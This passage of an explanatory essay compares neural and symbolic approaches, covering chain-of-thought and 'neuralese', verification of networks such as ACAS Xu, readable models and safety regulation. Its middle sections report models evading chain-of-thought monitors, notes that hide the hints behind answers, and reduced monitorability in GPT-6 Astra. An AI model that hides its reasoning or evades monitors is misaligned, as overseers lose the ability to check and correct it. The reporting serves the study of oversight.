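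The computer scientist François Chollet designed a series of tests around this criticism, beginning with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule, such as "colour each shape according to its number of holes", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, the second version, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that ordinary people could solve. Language models that answered directly scored 0%, and the best reasoning models scored in single digits. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

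The 95% score calls for some caution because the company reported it for its own product, and because developers can train on similar puzzles they make themselves. But each puzzle has a different rule, so a system that had only memorised patterns should score far below 95%. Together with the mathematics, the result is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't reason abstractly.

Some of the evidence for that claim is out of date. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent supporter of hybrid systems, reported asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence into Cyc's logical language. The result looked right at first, but it described a date touching a blue object. Three years later, Claude helped write 17 million lines of formal mathematics that compile without errors.

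The best remaining argument for combining networks with symbols is that symbolic methods can give people more assurance that an answer is right. If a model solves 95% of puzzles, people can't tell which of its answers are in the other 5%, and even with a much better model they would have to judge each new answer by the model's record. A proof checker lets them verify the proof instead, for any problem that somebody can state formally. Much the same applies when a model writes a short Python program to do a calculation instead of estimating the answer, or when Stockfish combines a network's evaluation of chess positions with an exact tree of legal moves.

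Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, is the best-known opponent of such combinations. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods built on human insight keep losing to general ones that use more data and computation, and he told *Nature* that adding a manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". This objection is strong against Cyc, whose makers wrote down what they knew about the world, but weaker against Lean. People wrote Lean's few rules of inference, but the system that uses them finds proofs by search and learning, as Sutton recommends.

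### Why language models write out their steps

It is not entirely clear whether a language model that solves such puzzles is reasoning with a network alone, because it usually writes a long series of notes first, called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues raised a Google model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 18% to 57% by showing it a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that in mid-2023 the company got its first convincing results from training models to form their own chains of thought.

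Writing helps because a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token. It processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. A layer can also look back at stored vectors for previous tokens, but these contain only what was available at its own depth. If a result first appears at layer 40, layer 10 can't use it, even many tokens later, unless the model writes something down and reads it back in at the first layer. So when a problem takes more consecutive steps than the model has layers, part of the reasoning has to pass through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring that text on this fact. It calls the opportunity new but fragile, since developers could change the design.

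Each token of the text carries at most about 17 bits, as in messages between models, while a hidden vector has a raw capacity of about 65,000 bits. Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits because few are that surprising. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.91 for GPT-4. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an average token in its test text carried only about 1.3 bits that GPT-4 couldn't predict.

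Tokens have the advantage of being exact. When a model writes "540", it commits to that number and discards any small errors in the vector behind it, much as a digital circuit turns 0.93 into 1.

### Feeding vectors back

A model can also skip the words. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Normally, the input for the next step is the embedding of the token that the model has just chosen. In their version, called Coconut, it is the final hidden vector itself:

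ordinary reasoning: next input = embedding(chosen token)

Coconut: next input = *h*

The model does this several times and then goes back to writing text. In one problem, a man runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the model must find the total distance he runs each week. A written solution has to begin with either 3 × 3 = 9 or 3 × 60 = 180. When Hao and colleagues checked which tokens the model's first vector would have produced, they found both 9 and 180 among the likely ones, which suggests that the vector represented both possible first steps.

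Keeping options open helped on logic problems with many dead ends, where a small model using Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words. On school arithmetic, the model scored lower with Coconut, at 34.1% compared with 42.9%. Perhaps arithmetic benefits more from exact intermediate results than from keeping options open, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

A different design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, lets the model compute for longer before it writes each token. It sends the vector through the same block of layers repeatedly:

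*s*₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*₀), *s*₂ = *R*(*e*, *s*₁), and so on

Here *e* is the encoded input, *s* is the vector that the block keeps revising, and *R* is the block. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model of this type with 3.5 billion weights and found that more repetitions improved its answers on reasoning tests. Unlike Coconut, the model still writes a token after every round of looping, but it can do more computation before each token.

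Researchers call reasoning in vectors "neuralese". Tools such as the Jacobian lens might recover some of it, as Hao and colleagues recovered the 9 and the 180, but a reader would again have to interpret hidden vectors instead of reading English.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the claim came from a single anonymous source. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

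Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the same post. The answer is compatible with a model that loops its layers and with one that doesn't. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have 200 separate layers or run 50 layers four times. In both cases, it would still have to write down a good part of any long calculation, so calling Astra a neuralese model would be an exaggeration. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the report that Astra uses recurrent depth.

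OpenAI confirms that Astra's notes reveal less than those of earlier models. In March 2026, it had called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the leak, it acknowledges a "substantial decrease", according to Gizmodo. The Stack reports that Astra often writes shorter notes that leave out what a monitor needs, and that the notes are sometimes empty or nearly so. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI says it has found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

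The company said it was confident that architecture changes had not caused the decrease. It pointed out that the decrease accompanies Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing anything first.

### Why the notes are getting less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looks for the causes at several stages of development. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well a model can solve problems without writing intermediate steps, and how well it can control what its written steps look like when told to change them.

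Wang and colleagues found that a model that predicts text better is also better at reasoning without notes, and that some changes in architecture also improve this kind of reasoning. A model can gain more control over its notes through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards it for good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their notes as they become more intelligent.

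The finding about architecture is in slight tension with OpenAI's September statement. If some architectures improve reasoning without notes, and such reasoning is associated with uninformative notes, then architecture can contribute to the problem. Both the finding and the statement may still be true, since Astra's changes could have had little effect. Outsiders can't check this while the architecture is secret.

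Wang and colleagues have some reason to call their two measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without notes may still write useful ones. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading a monitor in some tests. However, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better than Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

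Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI result that a small model with long notes can sometimes match a larger one with short notes. The small model is easier to monitor, but it takes more computation, which adds to the costs of a company that answers millions of requests.

### Notes as evidence of reasons

Long notes in plain English can mislead too. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame (2026), researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its notes 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava pointed out in July 2026 that a hint can influence the notes even if the model doesn't mention it there. By other measures, more than half of the explanations that had failed Anthropic's test counted as faithful for some models. The low percentages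 are therefore stronger evidence that notes are incomplete than that they are false.

A plausible explanation can make a reader less careful. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra had to find violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full notes. Nobody has explained the increase, and according to Exame, the number of records is unknown. In some cases from other studies, the notes revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

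Developers may be able to train models to write more useful notes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for notes that have high mutual information with its output, which roughly means that the notes make the output easier to predict. If an answer has a probability of 25% without the notes and 90% with them, the notes supply log₂(0.90/0.25), or about 1.8 bits, while empty notes supply none. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose notes had become less useful, one because its training had favoured short notes and another because it had learned to evade a monitor. The notes improved in all three.

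Their method needs neither human labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to please a monitor. But notes can help predict an answer without giving the reasons for it. If a model wrote only "the answer will be B", a reader could predict its answer perfectly and still not know why it chose B.

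## Representations in safety-critical systems

An engineer who certifies aircraft software has to show other people why it is safe, and a record of good answers is not enough. This work, known as assurance, makes three demands on the software and therefore on the representations inside it:

- traceability: every requirement leads to the parts that meet it, and every part leads back to a requirement;
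- bounded behaviour: the output stays within stated limits for all permitted inputs, including those nobody has tested;
- diagnosis: after a failure, investigators can find the part responsible and correct it.

Suppose a drone must turn away when another aircraft is close and approaching. A programmer might write:

IF distance < 500 metres AND closing speed > 0, THEN turn

A reviewer can compare a symbolic rule directly with the requirement it implements. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to code and the code back to requirements, so reviewers can find code that serves no requirement. It also requires tests that exercise the code thoroughly.

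These checks achieve little with a neural network. Its code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and a handful of tests can run every line. The network's safety depends on its weights. Each weight contributes to every piece of advice the network gives, so it traces to all the requirements at once, which doesn't help a reviewer. Requiring bounded behaviour is more promising, because engineers can sometimes establish it without knowing what any weight stands for.

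### From one table to 45 networks

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The system scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and gives the one with the lowest score.

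The original design looks up the scores in a table. Each entry belongs to one described situation, so an engineer who disagrees with the advice can find the entry and change it. But the table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a network that approximates the table's scores while keeping the same advice ranked best. Splitting the table and training a small network on each part made the networks about as fast as the table, and they performed as well in simulation. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 such networks, which together need less than three megabytes.

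The networks have no entry for a particular situation, so an engineer can no longer correct one piece of advice on its own. The networks also accept any distance or angle in a continuous range. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every value in that range.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a symbolic alternative to compressing the tables with a neural network. It uses a chart of yes-or-no tests in which identical branches appear only once. But the tests in such charts usually check single binary digits, so this chart may be no easier to understand than a network's weights.

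### Splitting a proof into cases

Katz and colleagues wrote down properties that the networks should have, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is in certain positions directly ahead. For each property, their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that breaks it. If Reluplex can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, everything in such a network except the ReLU steps is linear, and standard methods handle linear constraints easily. Each ReLU is also linear once one knows whether it is active, and passes its input on, or inactive, and gives zero. So a proof can take the cases separately. Consider a network with one input *x* between 0 and 3 and two hidden neurons:

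*y* = ReLU(*x* − 1) + ReLU(2 − *x*)

To prove that *y* never falls below 1, we check four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 2 | (*x* − 1) + (2 − *x*) = 1 |
| active | inactive | 2 to 3 | *x* − 1, which is at least 1 |
| inactive | active | 0 to 1 | 2 − *x*, which is at least 1 |
| inactive | inactive | none, since *x* can't be both below 1 and above 2 | none |

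The output is at least 1 in every case, so the property holds for every number between 0 and 3. The proof doesn't require knowing what either neuron represents.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by working out limits on each neuron's input. If *x* in the example were between 2.5 and 3, the first neuron would always be active and the second always inactive, so neither would need to be split into cases. When a trial solution breaks a ReLU's rule, Reluplex first tries to repair it by adjusting the numbers, and splits that neuron only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

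Katz and colleagues proved two properties about aircraft directly ahead for all 42 networks they tested them on. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, which took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, but the program ran out of time on four more.

A related property was precise but didn't capture what the designers wanted. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice in such situations. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the team learned that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

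ACAS Xu shows that people can verify a network without reading it, provided they can state in symbols the property they want to check. Stating the property was easy for ACAS Xu because the inputs already had names and units.

### How far verification reaches

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Three of those tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

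The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the network's properties, though some allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. The language problems use classifiers with about 4,000 weights that receive each sentence as 30 numbers. The proofs don't cover the separate language model that produces those numbers.

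Traffic signs gave the worst results. The best tool found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and no tool proved a single property.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such classifier, described by Ladner and colleagues, gets 57% of CIFAR-10 photographs right. For only 35% could α,β-CROWN prove that no change of up to 3% in each number would make the answer wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% on these photographs measures resistance to one standard attack. A better attack could still succeed, so the figure is not a guarantee of this kind.

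The verifiers have faults too. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. On the vision transformers, another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties hold. It received full points because nobody found a counterexample. Yet ten of its answers to other problems had failed the organisers' checks, and when there is no counterexample to compare against, the scoring can't distinguish a better method from a faulty one.

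The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, as Lean does for mathematics. This will matter more if people stop reading the verifiers' code as well. The makers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, created it with Claude over two months.

### Why "there is a pedestrian" is hard to specify

The rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" is harder to verify than the rule about distance, although it looks just as simple. Verification requires a condition on the network's inputs, which here are pixels. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, which is largely why a network is used to recognize one.

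Researchers therefore prove narrower claims. In the competition's object-detection problems, they take a particular picture and check whether the network still finds the same object after any small change to the pixels. A proof covers only that picture and its near copies. Another set of problems concerns camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the scenes that a proof covers. In one set of problems, a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools must check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance as the scene varies slightly. The best tools solved 20 of 21 such problems. This property is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the definition of "a vehicle ten metres ahead" is now a learned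 network too. If the generator never draws a white lorry against a bright sky, the proof does not cover that case.

The same difficulty affects the diagnosis of accidents. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions whenever the label changed, so it could not predict her path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

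Investigators could identify these faults because they concerned labels and the rules for using them. But a log of labels doesn't show why the perception system kept changing them.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should often avoid this problem by choosing a different model. Her 2019 paper is called *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

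1. In high-stakes decisions, people need to see how a model reaches its answers so that they can find and contest mistakes.
2. An explanation added to an opaque model is a second, simpler model, and must sometimes be wrong about the first. If it were always right, it could replace the first.
3. For many such decisions, especially those based on records whose entries have clear meanings, a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
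4. So nobody should use an opaque model where a readable one performs as well.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Her team produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. These results may partly reflect how hard it is to predict reoffending by any method.

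A medical example better supports the claim that people need to see a model's reasons. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a system that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The paper's model gives a separate score to each fact about the patient, and to a few pairs of facts, then adds the scores. Doctors could therefore see the asthma effect and remove it. The model also predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

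Seeing how a model works does not necessarily help people find its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), participants used models to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its serious mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Doctors who study a model before a hospital adopts it may do better than these participants, who judged one estimate after another.

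The claim about accuracy is weakest for photographs and sound, where individual inputs have no useful meaning. Rudin's group tried to extend the argument to pictures in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and its accuracy is within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But it compares hidden vectors rather than what a person sees, and in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely noticeable changes to images can make such a network match part of a picture with something that looks quite different.

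Rudin's conclusion seems right for loans, parole and many medical scores, at least as a reason to try a readable model first. It gives little guidance where no readable model performs nearly as well as a neural network.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

Another approach keeps the network and derives rules from its answers. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik had a network classify many examples, including invented ones, and built a decision tree from the results. On four datasets, the trees' fidelity, the percentage of test cases in which they gave the same answer as the networks, was roughly 86% to 96%. The trees were also more accurate than ones learned directly from the data, so extraction can be a good way to get a readable model.

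The tree is weaker evidence about the network it approximates. Even a tree with very high fidelity can differ from the network in the cases that matter most. Suppose that a million recorded encounters between aircraft include 100 near-collisions. A tree that agrees with the network in every ordinary encounter but in none of the near-collisions has a fidelity of 99.99%. An engineer who certifies the network based on that tree has learned nothing about the network's behaviour in an emergency. If the tree is good enough, the simplest solution is to use it and discard the network, as Rudin also recommends.

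### Hybrid designs

When a task needs learned perception, designers can still make the later steps readable. In a concept bottleneck, a network first predicts named concepts, then bases its final answer only on them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this on X-rays of arthritic knees in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see how the estimated severity of the arthritis changes.

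The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. For bird species, the best version was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. But the concept scores can carry hidden information. If the network scores "bone spur" as 0.83 for one hospital's patients and 0.87 for another's, the final step can learn to use that difference, and a doctor who reads both as "probably yes" won't notice. Even if designers prevent such leaks, the concepts don't show how the network gets from the X-ray to "bone spur".

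Logical constraints can also shape what a network learns. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, users question a trained network in formal logic, decide which answers are unacceptable, and add constraints for further training. One constraint might be that people with the same risk should get the same outcome, whatever group they belong to. Training can enforce a rule only if its truth comes in degrees, so the method gives each formula a value between 0 and 1. With one common definition, the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" has the value

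1 − *p* + *pb*

where *p* is how strongly the network detects a pedestrian and *b* is how strongly it brakes. If *p* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the value is only 0.28. Raising *b* to 0.9 brings it to 0.91, as intended. But lowering *p* to 0.1 brings it to 0.92, so a network can satisfy the rule by failing to detect the pedestrian. Labelled examples have to prevent this.

A network trained only on labels for the final decision may not learn the right concepts. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues give an example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). If a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a network that confuses the two will still stop correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that lets emergency vehicles pass red lights. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* calls such errors reasoning shortcuts and proposes that users find them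 by querying the network. Users would still need pictures that contain either pedestrians or a red light, but not both.

A third design leaves the network alone and puts a rule-based monitor around it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye give a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

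Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *t* is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* before reacting and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, *t* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8, the required gap is about 29 metres. A learned system can control the rear car without restriction until the gap shrinks to that distance, and then the monitor brakes.

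Anyone can trace this rule to its purpose, prove what follows from it and check it after an accident. But the monitor needs a measurement of the gap to the car in front. If that measurement comes from a learned vision system that misses the car, the monitor won't brake. Radar can reduce this dependence because it measures distance directly, though the relevant echoes still have to be separated from the rest.

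### What regulators require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second round of guidance on machine learning in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Under what EASA calls learning assurance, developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, justify the data and the training process, and show that the network performs well enough on new inputs. EASA doesn't expect them to trace each weight to a requirement. Pilots need explanations that are clear and relevant to their task, while engineers and accident investigators need recorded data and more detail. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, with a consultation until February 2026.

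Formal proofs can supply some of this evidence. For the verification competition, the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long a component will last. Seven tools solved all 62 problems about these networks.

The EU AI Act, a general law from 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks, and the systems must keep logs. People seriously affected by certain decisions based on these systems' output can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules don't require anyone to understand a network's hidden vectors, so a provider could use an opaque model and still comply, given good documentation and suitable supervision.

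Most of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft fall under the Act only indirectly, since EU aviation rules have to take its requirements into account.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

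Some researchers want proofs to cover much more capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

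For uncertain outcomes, the proof might show that the probability of a violation stays below a chosen limit. As with ACAS Xu, nobody would have to read the AI's weights. For example, an opaque AI could propose a plan for running a power grid, and the operators would use it only if it passed verification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023).

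Andrew Dickson disputes such ambitions in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it, and that nobody has models of people, cells or societies detailed enough to rule out serious harm. "Harm" is even harder to specify than "pedestrian". Defenders reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a guarantee can be useful if its assumptions are explicit. This reply is convincing for limited tasks such as running a power grid, but less convincing for an AI that can talk to anyone about anything.

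Any readable account of a neural network leaves out detail. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose developing tools that guarantee a limit on how much the omitted detail can affect the result. An auditor could then rely on a short description of a network without checking every activation. They hope to adapt methods from physics that describe a system at a coarse scale and show when finer details stop mattering. This is a research plan, and it depends on networks having scales that separate in this way, which nobody has yet established for large language models.
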